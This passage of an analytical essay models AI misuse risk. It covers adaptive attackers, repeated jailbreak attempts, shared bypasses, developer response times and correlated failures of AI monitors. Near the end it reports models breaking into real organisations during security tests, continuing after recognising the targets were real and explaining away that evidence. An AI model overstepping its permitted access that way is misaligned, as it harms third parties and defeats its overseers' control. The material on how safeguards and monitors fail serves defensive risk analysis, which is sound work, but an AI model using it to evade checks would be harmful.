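With a fixed split, disguise accounts for 8 of the 9.6 successes, so making it ten times harder removes most of the risk. If attackers always take the better route, they all switch to pieces, and their success rate falls only from 0.001 to 0.0008. Compared with the original 9.6 successes, that is a 17% reduction. Lowering the success rate of disguise below 0.0008 has no further effect until the developer also makes pieces harder.

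The actual result will often lie in between. If half of the people who use disguise switch, 5.2 successes remain, a reduction of 46%. If they all give up instead, 1.6 successes remain, a reduction of 83%, which is better than the fixed-split estimate. Such deterrence sometimes appears in risk studies. Ezell and colleagues cite an analysis by von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan in which protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles strongly discourages terrorists from using the missiles.

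The benefit of some improvements depends much less on how attackers choose. If the developer instead cut both success rates to 0.0005, the risk would fall by 48% with the original split and by 50% if attackers always took the better route. A developer that knew little about how attackers choose might reasonably prefer this to a 75% reduction that could turn out to be only 20%.

### Letting the model choose the attack

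The National Research Council's committee offered several ways to make attack probabilities an output of the model. The simplest is the "bioterrorist decision tree" described in National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report. It turns each point where terrorists choose into a decision node. Chance nodes have a probability on every branch, but at a decision node the software works backwards from the end of the tree and picks the branch with the highest expected damage. If a new vaccine makes one agent less deadly, the model's attacker may switch to another without the experts being asked again.

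To build such a tree, an analyst needs to know the attackers' options and goals, and what they expect each option to accomplish. The department's point about expected consequences applies here, because an analyst who puts the true consequences into the tree assumes that terrorists know them. A decision node also gives the best option a probability of one, even if it is only slightly better than the next best. In the AI example, it would predict that everybody uses disguise at first, but a fifth of attempts do not.

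Paté-Cornell and Guikema proposed a softer rule, which makes the probability of each attack proportional to how attractive it looks to the attacker. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, object that a rational attacker would take the best option. The choice of rule makes little difference in the AI example: if attractiveness is just the chance of success, the benefit of the new safeguard is 21% under the softer rule, compared with 20% if every attacker takes the better route.

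Game models also include the defender's decision. In the version that the National Academies chapter describes, the defender first chooses what to invest in, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. The model looks for the investment d that gives

minimum over d of [maximum over a of (minimum over m of damage(d, a, m))]

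where a is the attack and m is the response. It needs no attack probabilities, but it does need both sides' budgets and options, and an estimate of the damage for every combination. It also assumes that the attacker wants to maximise exactly what the defender wants to minimise. This errs on the side of caution. If terrorists actually have some other aim, they will do no more damage than the model predicts, provided that the list of attacks is complete.

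In other games, each side has its own goals, and the analyst looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The usual calculation requires each side to know the other's goals and beliefs, or at least requires both to agree on how likely each possibility is. Rios and Rios Insua find this implausible for counterterrorism, where both sides try to hide that information.

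None of these models can include an attack that its builders haven't thought of. The committee therefore also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. Red teaming is a fairly cheap way to find what the defender has overlooked, but it doesn't directly show how to divide a budget between defences.

### Uncertainty about what attackers want

Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between asking experts for attack probabilities and assuming that everyone knows everything. It treats attackers as people who pursue goals, and the defender as someone who is unsure what those goals are. For a defender who moves first, Rios and Rios Insua suggest the following procedure:

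1. Pick one of the possible defences.
2. Draw at random a set of goals and beliefs that the attacker might have.
3. Work out which attack would best serve an attacker with those goals and beliefs who has seen that defence.
4. Repeat the draw thousands of times, and use the share of draws in which each attack comes out best as its probability.
5. Do the same for every other defence.

The result is P(attack given defence), a separate set of attack probabilities for each option open to the defender.

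A numerical example is simpler because the terrorists can't see the defence. The US government is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. It thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces one type of terrorist and a 20% chance of another, and is uncertain about the goals and beliefs of both. In 10,000 simulated draws, the first type attempts a hijacking 84% of the time and the second type 39% of the time. The overall probability of an attempt is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39, or 75%. On a scale from 0 to 100 that covers both cost and safety, using marshals scores 74.0 and not using them scores 45.9. The inputs are invented, but with the same scores for the possible outcomes, marshals would remain the better choice at any probability of an attempt above about 31%.

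Attackers also have beliefs about the defender, which may include beliefs about what the defender thinks of them, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua model as many of these layers as the available intelligence supports. They give the next layer a distribution that expresses ignorance, then check whether the recommendation depends on that distribution. If it does, the defender needs more information before acting.

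This still requires a great deal of expert judgement, because someone has to supply the distributions of goals and beliefs, and DHS's complaint about missing data applies to those as well. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied event trees, games and combined methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that judging the attacker's choices directly was complex, particularly because attackers adapt to the defences, and that modelling the attacker's decision helped to break the task into parts. Parnell had chaired the committee that criticised DHS, so he was hardly neutral, but the argument is plausible. An expert on a group's aims and an expert on laboratory methods can each answer the questions they know about without having to guess the attacker's final choice.

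### Choosing a defence without settling on one probability

A defender might have no good basis for even a distribution of the attacker's beliefs. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation for this situation. The defender lists the sets of attack probabilities that are consistent with what it knows, finds the highest expected loss that each defence could suffer across the list, and picks the defence for which that figure is lowest. They don't carry out the calculation for their two-plan example, but their numbers are enough to do so. The expected deaths are:

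| Defence | No useful research | Research on B | Research on both | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defence is much safer, but it leads to an extra 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker turns out to be unable to do any useful research. A defender with some idea of the attacker's abilities may not want to accept those extra deaths. If the only real possibilities were no research and research on both plans, defending only against B would be better on average for anyone more than about 77% sure that the attacker could do no research.

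The recommendation also depends on which possibilities are on the list. Adding a far-fetched one can change it, because the method doesn't account for how likely each possibility is.

Another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples shows how a robust choice can differ from one based on beliefs about the attacker. A defender has two sites, each with half the defensive resources, and a site's chance of surviving an attack equals its share of the resources. The attacker can't see how the resources are divided but can see the defender move some of them. The defender believes that the attacker overestimates the protection at the first site. The best plan under adversarial risk analysis is to move 15% of the resources to the second site, which the attacker will then attack with probability 94%. This gives the defender about a 63% chance of stopping the attack. If the defender has misjudged the attacker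 and the attacker chooses the first site, the chance is only 35%. A robust defender would leave the resources evenly divided and have a 50% chance either way.

### When an event tree can still work

Supporters of event trees can reply that a tree can include a branch for every choice the attacker might make, with probabilities that reflect the analyst's uncertainty. Probability theory allows this, and the two-plan example fits easily into a tree that branches first on what the attacker learns from research.

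The later branches also have to change. An attacker who uses B only after learning that it will work succeeds with probability 1, not 0.6. If an analyst puts 0.6 on the branch for choosing B but leaves the original 0.6 on the branch for its success, the calculated chance of a successful attack with B will be 36% instead of 60%. This is the same mistake as using a safeguard's stand-alone miss rate for attempts that have already beaten another safeguard.

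The reply holds fully when the analyst only wants to know the current risk. If attackers have already adjusted to the existing defences, the 80/20 split between disguise and pieces includes that adjustment, and the estimate of 9.6 successes per 10,000 attempts is correct. The reply can also hold when the analyst is comparing defences, if they estimate the attackers' choices separately for each one. Ezell and colleagues say that analysts should reassess the probabilities after a new defence, and that it may be better to show the new estimate alongside the baseline than to replace the baseline, because analysts often can't tell whether terrorists have noticed the change. Adversarial risk analysis is one way to produce the new estimate, and analysts can put its results directly on the branches of a tree.

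The reply fails when analysts use one set of attack probabilities to compare several defences, and widening the uncertainty around those probabilities does not help. Suppose a developer thinks the split between disguise and pieces is equally likely to be 70/30 or 90/10. The average is still 80/20, so the developer will expect the new safeguard to remove 75% of the risk, as before. Experts in the DHS assessment expressed this kind of uncertainty by giving a distribution for each probability, but the National Research Council's committee showed that using only the averages would have left the analysis unchanged.

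A tree also fails if attackers can see its results and respond to them, unless the analyst can find an estimate that stays correct after attackers have read it. For AI misuse, a more common difficulty may be that attackers don't have to commit to one route. Someone whose disguised request fails can try breaking it into pieces a minute later, so a tree that gives each attacker a single choice would understate the chance that some route eventually works.

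## Estimating how long AI safeguards hold under repeated attempts

The original three-safeguard tree gives each attempt a 0.1% chance of getting past all three safeguards. That would be reassuring if everyone tried only once, but trying again with an AI model may take only a few seconds. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

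1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try independently has a 0.001 chance of getting past the safeguard, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% over 100 tries and 63% over 1,000. An analyst therefore has to decide what counts as an attempt before filling in the event tree. If the tree assumes 1,000 attempts a year and each is a single try, about one succeeds. If each attempt is one person trying 100 times, about 95 succeed.

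### Learning, bans and repeated tries

Attackers who learn from their failures succeed sooner than the formula predicts. Suppose the first try has a 0.001 chance of success, and each failure multiplies the chance on the next try by 1.01. The chance of success within 100 tries is then 16% instead of 9.5%. Half of these attackers get through within about 210 tries, compared with about 690 if they learn nothing.

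Bans reduce an attacker's chance of success. If each failed try carries a 5% risk of a ban, an attacker with one account has only about a 2% chance of ever succeeding, however many times they are willing to try. But if they can open 50 accounts, their chance goes back up to 63%. The effectiveness of a ban therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to get another account.

The formula can also overstate the danger. Suppose the 0.001 is an average over a thousand attackers, one of whom has a method that always works while the others have no chance. Even if everyone tries 1,000 times, still only 0.1% of attackers succeed.

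A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by testing repeated attacks directly. OpenAI's safety report for one of its models, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a test with attackers that adjust their strategy over a conversation. For a budget of n attacks, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The model is tested without its usual classifiers, so the results can be used to estimate a figure for refusal training but not for the whole tree.

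### Measuring safeguards in hours

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) measures the strength of safeguards in hours of effort instead of number of attempts. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to show that the expected harm stays below a threshold T.

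The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask, then pays a red team to get answers to them. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be without safeguards. The results give a curve for each red team member showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given number of hours.

The results are only useful if the red team is at least as dangerous as the attackers it represents. Its members should be better at evading safeguards than the average novice and have at least the same resources, including money to buy a bypass on the black market. They should also earn more when they succeed. Clymer and colleagues advise against hiring anyone who owns shares in the developer, because a shareholder would have a reason to fail.

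Constant bans would leave the red team little time to test anything else, so the developer tests bans separately. In the main test, it tells people when they would have lost their account and adds a time penalty for each ban. Another team works out the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts, and experts adjust it for illegal methods the team can't try. If someone spends 20 hours on the requests and triggers three bans with a 10-hour penalty each, their total on the curve is 50 hours. A single average penalty could still mislead, because people who trigger few bans may also replace accounts quickly.

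In the example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered bypasses. Experts judge that a novice would benefit from no more than three answers a day, but a red-team member who found a bypass could work through the whole set of requests before the next update. The test therefore also triggers an update after every three fulfilled requests.

### From hours to expected harm

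To turn these curves into a risk estimate, Clymer and colleagues ask how long attackers are willing to keep going. Some give up after a few weeks and others after a year. The distribution of these times, f(t), is their "willingness to pay". A "time-cost curve", p(t), gives the probability that someone who spends time t will succeed. With a attempts a year and damage D from each success, the yearly risk is

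R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

if there is no assistant, and

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

if there is an assistant with safeguards. The integrals average the chance of success over attackers who give up at different times. The difference, R(post) − R(none), is the assistant's uplift, the harm it adds. (The published equation for R(none) uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, but the definitions call for p_none.)

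Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none. They also use tests of the model's capabilities to estimate p_pre, the success curve with an unprotected assistant. The red team's results then convert p_pre into p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The attacker reaches the same chance of success as with an unprotected assistant, but E(r) later.

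For example, suppose a novice who makes three requests a day has a 1% chance of success after 60 days with an unprotected assistant. If getting those 180 requests past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the novice needs 150 days to reach 1%. Now suppose there are ten attempts a year, half by people who stop after 60 days and half by people who stop after 150. With invented success rates, the result might be:

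| Situation | Success rate after 60 days | Success rate after 150 days | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 3% | 0.2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.3% | 1% | 0.065 |

The safeguards reduce the assistant's uplift from 0.18 extra successes a year to 0.045.

### What the calculation assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions:

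1. A novice has to spend at least two weeks to have any chance of success.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent.
4. The assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant, and simply spend longer evading safeguards.
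6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

They accept that some of these are false but think that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious inputs.

The independence assumption is the hardest to compensate for. The equations calculate an average, which can be correct even when attempts tend to succeed or fail together, provided the success curve is right. But the curve depends on E(r). If the red team measures E(r) before anyone publishes a shared bypass, the result reflects the effort of people who have to find their own. Once a bypass is public, E(r) could fall to almost nothing for everyone.

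The assumption about requests leaves out another kind of adaptation. Someone who finds that the assistant's safeguards are strong on one topic could look for those answers elsewhere and use the assistant for the rest, much like the attackers described earlier who switched routes. Letting the red team work on requests in any order accounts for part of this, since its members can start with the easy ones.

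Taken literally, the assumption also implies that attackers keep using the assistant even when evading its safeguards takes more time than the assistant saves. In that case, p_post can fall below p_none, meaning attackers do worse with the assistant than without it. Real attackers would stop using it, so a cautious analyst should never let p_post fall below p_none.

### When a shared bypass appears

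Clymer and colleagues run a simulation to see how much time the developer would have if the safeguards suddenly failed. Novices begin their attempts at random times. On a chosen day a shared bypass appears, and from then on the assistant is as helpful as an unprotected one. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and advance faster from there. Averaged over many runs, the yearly risk climbs after the bypass appears and eventually levels off.

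In the example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because causing the harm takes a novice months of work, even with full help from the assistant. The developer has promised to keep testing after release and to correct any dangerous weakness within a month, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant. That is fast enough to keep the risk below the threshold.

These figures are illustrative, since Clymer and colleagues describe theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and chose the one-month response time arbitrarily. That month begins only when the developer identifies the problem. If the risk takes three months to cross the threshold and a repair takes one, the developer has two months to notice the bypass. Noticing it in that time seems realistic if the bypass circulates on public forums, but less so if a small group keeps it to itself.

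The simulation also assumes that a bypass doesn't attract more attackers. If a bypass would let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a month is far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

### Adding a shared bypass to the tree

The three-safeguard tree can handle a shared bypass if the analyst divides the year into the time when a bypass is open and the time when it isn't. Suppose one bypass a year defeats refusal training and the classifier but leaves account review working as before. While the bypass is open, 10% of attempts get through instead of 0.1%. If w is the fraction of the year for which it is open, the number of attempts that get through is

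1,000 × [(1 − w) × 0.001 + w × 0.1]

With a 5% chance of harm from each attempt that gets through, the results are:

| Time until the bypass is closed | Attempts that get through per year | Expected harms per year |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 1 | 0.05 |
| One day | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| One week | 3 | 0.14 |
| One month | 9 | 0.46 |
| Three months | 26 | 1.3 |

The risk estimate therefore depends on response time as well as the miss rates. Cutting response time from a month to a week removes about two-thirds of the expected harm, even though the safeguards are no harder to beat. The frequency of bypasses matters equally, since w is the number of bypasses per year multiplied by the average time each stays open (assuming they don't overlap). That average can be much longer than the typical time. If a developer closes nine bypasses in a day each and the tenth takes six months, the average is 19 days.

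Response time matters most when the safeguards are otherwise strong. When 5% of attackers in the tree are skilled, about 26 attempts a year get through even without a shared bypass, and a month-long bypass raises this only to 32.

The calculation assumes that every attacker knows about the bypass as soon as it opens. If only a tenth of them knew about it, a month-long bypass would raise the yearly total to about 2 instead of 9. If news of the bypass tripled the rate of attempts during that month, the total would be about 26. If attackers waited and made all 1,000 attempts while a bypass was open, 100 would get through, whether it was open for a week or a month.

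The 5% chance of harm may be an overestimate for these extra attempts, because people who rely on someone else's bypass are probably less skilled than those who beat the safeguards themselves.

### How much expert effort safeguards withstand

An analyst estimating how often bypasses will appear can start with how long experts take to find one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared two leading models released six months apart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the newer model's. By then, the institute had found a shared bypass in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

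Safeguards have improved unevenly. In a talk that month, Davies (2025, *State of Jailbreaks*) put the effort needed to break them at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The UK AI Security Institute attributes such gaps largely to how much work developers put into their defences. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. An analyst therefore shouldn't use a figure for biological misuse in an event tree about fraud, even for the same model.

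More recent results cover cyber misuse. The news site The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a shared bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the institute found shared bypasses for the next model in every round of testing, often within hours. By contrast, Anthropic says that government testers, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing its Claude Fable 5 model before the June 2026 release without finding a shared bypass.

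| Model | Misuse tested | Expert effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older of two leading models, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | Shared bypass |
| Newer of the two, six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | Shared bypass |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Shared bypass |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours | Shared bypass in every round |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyber and other misuse | Thousands of hours in total | No shared bypass found |
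| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cyber and biological | Four outside teams | No bypass that met the test's criteria |

These results are hard to compare. For GPT-5.6, the institute could see the conversation monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and immediate feedback from the classifiers, none of which real attackers have. The tests also define success differently. For GPT-6 Astra, a bypass counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI means to block, and the company then checked how much of the model's ability survived. OpenAI's own searches found new bypasses that produced help with developing exploits, and the company then took steps to block those bypasses.

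Fixing a known bypass also reveals little about unknown ones. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, to search automatically for bypasses in GPT-5.6. The best attack succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, but on none after repairs. Yet the institute kept finding other bypasses and expects further testing to find more like them.

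### From testing hours to the number of bypasses

A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours on average to bypass might deter a lone novice, who would need far longer. But if bypasses are shared, only one person has to find one. Suppose a novice needs 700 hours on average, 100 times as long as the expert, and every hour of searching has the same chance of success. A novice who gives up after ten hours then has a 1.4% chance of finding a bypass. If 100 novices each spend ten hours, the chance that at least one finds it is 76%. To estimate how often bypasses appear, an analyst therefore needs the total time people spend searching as well as the effort one person would need.

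The same reasoning applies when testers find nothing. If 3,000 hours of testing turn up no bypass and each hour has an equal and independent chance of success, that chance could still be as high as one in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, 10,000 equally skilled hours after release would produce ten bypasses on average. Real testing hours aren't independent, since testers often try similar ideas, so the true range is probably wider. Thousands of hours without a bypass are much better evidence than a few hours, but they don't justify an estimate of zero bypasses.

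### How quickly developers respond

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic responded to a reported way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon reported a way to get it to identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government responded by imposing export controls. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals immediately but couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new classifier against the reported technique and restored access on 1 July.

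Anthropic describes the bypass as minor and narrow, and says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The case still shows why an event tree should distinguish stopping a bypass from repairing it. Suspending the model stopped the technique within three days of release, but users waited another 19 days for the model to return. A developer can respond very quickly by withdrawing a model, but it will probably hesitate to do so for every report. An analyst should therefore consider what the developer would do about a bypass of a given severity, rather than assume it will always choose the fastest response.

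Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that could help with this. The scale scores a bypass on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Ease of discovery affects how many attackers will have the bypass before the developer closes it. The draft also allows a higher rating for weaknesses that will take a long time to fix, which would account for most of the average response time.

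Repairs may be incomplete. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that the remaining cases might yield only information too vague to help an attacker. For a more dangerous bypass, a remaining success rate of 1% would be a problem. By the retry formula, an attacker making 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer banned them first. Treating a bypass as closed on the day the developer issues an update is also risky. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the institute's six-hour bypass of GPT-5.5, but the institute could not verify the final version.

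Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), people can run their own copies and switch off any separate classifier. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can also remove refusal training cheaply, and that the developer can't patch weaknesses in copies it doesn't host. There may also be no account to ban. In the three-safeguard tree, all 1,000 attempts would then reach the final branch, and a faster response from the developer wouldn't reduce that number.

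## Counting one model's flaw across many deployments

The calculations so far have followed attempts to misuse a single system, but a popular model runs in many places at once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the second International AI Safety Report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. An analyst who has a failure rate for one deployment, meaning one place where the model runs, can multiply it by the number of deployments to get the average number of failures. That average doesn't show whether the failures will come one at a time or all on the same day. Nuclear engineers have a related problem with backup equipment and have collected data on it for decades.

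### How nuclear engineers count shared failures

Engineers start by sorting a plant's equipment into groups that could fail together. According to the NRC, the members of a group are usually similar in ways such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Two pumps of the same make, serviced by the same crew, normally count as a group.

Two NRC guides, NUREG/CR-4780 and NUREG/CR-5485, describe the standard ways of putting numbers on these groups. The simplest is the beta-factor model. If each component fails with probability Q, the model splits Q into two parts:

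- Failures of that component alone: (1 − β) × Q
- Failures with a shared cause: β × Q

It assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group. That makes no difference in a group of two, but in a group of four it is often too pessimistic, since a shared cause might disable only two or three.

The alpha-factor model keeps track of these partial failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, give the formula for a group of m components:

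α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the number of failure events that disabled exactly k components. Alpha factors are shares of events, while beta is a share of one component's failures, so their values differ even when calculated from the same records. Suppose a pair of pumps has 100 failure events, 10 of which disable both pumps. Then α_2 is 0.1. But each pump fails in 55 of the events, 45 alone and 10 with the other, so β is 10/55, or 18%. An analyst who uses the alpha factor in a beta-factor formula will underestimate the risk by almost half.

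For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues report an α_2 of about 1.1%, which corresponds to a β of about 2%. They also report that the share of events that disable both pumps is 1.5% for design problems, 1.9% for human error and 3.5% for environmental causes such as debris. An engineer who finds debris in one pump should therefore worry about the other more than the average suggests. The NRC makes a similar adjustment when it assesses a deficiency that could have affected every redundant component in a system.

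The same habit would be useful for AI. If a monitor misses an attack because of a random fluctuation, other copies will probably catch it, but they will probably miss it too if the cause was that nobody included that kind of attack in the training data.

Even the nuclear figures are uncertain. US plants recorded 164 common-cause failures in the five years from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. Ma and colleagues warn that this decline makes the factors increasingly hard to estimate. The factors also vary widely between types of equipment, and are much higher for strainers than for pumps. AI monitors have no comparable public record, so an analyst who applies a beta factor from pumps to them is mostly guessing.

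### Two monitors and a third

Suppose a developer has two monitors that watch an AI agent for dangerous actions, and each misses 1% of them. If the monitors fail independently, both miss the same action 0.01% of the time. With a β of 0.1, each monitor has a 0.1% chance of a shared failure and a 0.9% chance of failing alone, so the chance that both miss is

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108, or about 0.11%

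This is eleven times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared term. A third monitor of the same kind lowers the total only to 0.10%. If the monitors failed independently, a third would have lowered the total from 0.01% to 0.0001%, so with three monitors the independent estimate is a thousand times too low.

Making the two existing monitors less alike would help the developer more than adding a third. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the chance that both miss to about 0.06%.

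The beta-factor model is harsh on the third monitor because it assumes that any shared failure affects all three. An alpha-factor count could be kinder. Here is a hypothetical result for 10,000 dangerous actions:

| Monitors that miss the action | Actions | Alpha factor |
|---|---|---|
| One only | 252 | 0.92 |
| Exactly two | 18 | 0.066 |
| All three | 4 | 0.015 |

If the misses are spread evenly, each monitor still misses 100 actions, or 1%, and any two of them miss 10 of the same actions, or 0.1%. But only 4 get past all three, so the third monitor catches 60% of what the other two miss. A test of two monitors can't distinguish this case from one where the third catches nothing the other two miss. The developer has to run all three on the same actions and count how many get past all of them.

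Some shared failures shouldn't go into a beta factor. Ma and colleagues distinguish redundant digital systems that fail for the same reason from a single digital failure that disables several pieces of equipment, and they recommend modelling the second kind explicitly. For example, if both monitors rely on one company's servers, the analyst should give an outage of those servers its own branch, on which both monitors fail.

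### Adding up failures across deployments

Monitors back each other up, so harm requires all of them to fail, and correlation makes that more likely. With separate deployments, each failure does its own damage, and correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures, which is the number of deployments multiplied by the failure probability.

Take a million deployments, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is one. The table shows how the rest of the picture changes if failures come in batches, with the batches independent of each other:

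| How failures arrive | Any failure in a year | Ten or more | A thousand or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 63% | 1 in 9 million | Practically zero |
| In batches of 10 | 9.5% | 9.5% | Practically zero |
| In batches of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All million together | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Correlation makes a year without failures more likely, but it also makes a disastrous year worse. With batches of 1,000, a developer would probably see no failures for centuries.

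Assuming perfect correlation can also understate the chance of many failures. Compared with independence, perfect correlation makes ten or more failures about nine times as likely, while failures in batches of ten make them more than 800,000 times as likely. An analyst estimating the chance of exceeding some level of damage therefore has to consider how many deployments a typical flaw would affect, because the answer may not lie between the results for independence and perfect correlation.

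An unknown failure rate shared by all copies of a model is enough to give the number of failures a fat tail, even if the copies don't fail at the same moment. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model has no flaw and a 10% chance that it has one. If the flaw exists, each deployment has an independent ten-in-a-million chance of failing each year. Across a million deployments, the expected number of failures per year is one, but the chance of ten or more is about 5%.

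Whether this matters depends on how the damage grows with the number of failures. If a thousand failures do exactly a thousand times the damage of one, the expected damage is the same in every row. Large batches raise the expected damage if, for example, emergency services can cope with one failure a year for a thousand years but not with a thousand in a day. Spread-out failures also give the developer time to learn from the early ones.

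Both effects can occur in the same system. Suppose a million deployments each have the two monitors above and face one dangerous action a year. If the monitors were independent, about 100 actions a year would get past both of them across all the deployments. With a β of 0.1, about 1,080 would. Correlation between the monitors raises the average number of misses, while any correlation between the deployments determines whether the misses are spread out or happen together.

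### Three observed cases

Ordinary software provides the best-known example of a flaw shared by millions of copies. The AI cases are harder to count.

| Case | Scale | Cause | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | A faulty update triggered a bug in security software | Company withdrew the update in 78 minutes; 97% of affected software was back after six days |
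| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT, with hundreds of millions of weekly users | Changes in training made the model flatter people | Company began to restore the old version after three days, which took about a day |
| Claude security tests, 2026 | Seven test runs with four models | An open internet connection, and models that kept attacking | Anthropic stopped the tests the day it began its review; one run had gone unnoticed since January |

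The CrowdStrike outage came from a shared flaw. The bug was already in the company's software, and the update triggered it only on Windows computers that were online during those 78 minutes. Repairs took days because crashed computers couldn't download the corrected file, and staff had to fix many of them by hand.

The GPT-4o update also introduced a shared flaw, this time in the model's weights. OpenAI said afterwards that new training signals, including users' thumbs-up ratings, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Every user had a model with the same tendency, though not every conversation went wrong. The company first changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, then restored the previous version. Because OpenAI hosts the model, it could send the repair to every user through the same channel that had delivered the flaw.

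The Claude incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to the security company Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations, and later found a seventh. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

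Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular traced all four companies' cases to the same issue. She argues that this makes them a story about managing a supplier, whereas four unrelated breakouts would have been a story about what models can do. (OpenAI's models also broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but they did it by exploiting an unknown software flaw.)

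### Telling a shared setting from a shared flaw

An analyst can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setting by seeing what happens when only one of them changes. In Irregular's tests, the model changed and the setting stayed the same. Models from four developers got into real systems, which points to the setting, because a fault in Claude's training would not explain what Gemini did.

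By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during testing, and the model still took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Correcting Irregular's mistake would not have prevented those actions, so something about the model was also a cause.

Anthropic's view shifted in the same direction. In July 2026 it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. Its fuller assessment in September found recurring recklessness and biased reasoning in the models, which tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of the incident's output separately, they judged 79% of it to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had included a clear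 statement of this for about 1% of its actions.

The incidents show that a shared setting exposed a flaw that different models had to different degrees. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini stopped once it recognised that it had reached real companies. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on.

An event tree should have separate branches for the setting and the flaw. One branch covers whether the environment is open to the internet, and the next covers whether the model attacks a real system if so. Closing the connection would have protected every developer's tests, while retraining Claude would have helped only Anthropic's.

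### How alike the copies behave

Copies of a model share the same weights, and therefore the same training data. They often also share classifiers and receive the provider's updates at about the same time. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, treats data and models as weak points for a whole system, since a defect in either can affect everything the system does. But copies differ in their prompts, tools, permissions and versions, and most models choose their words partly at random.

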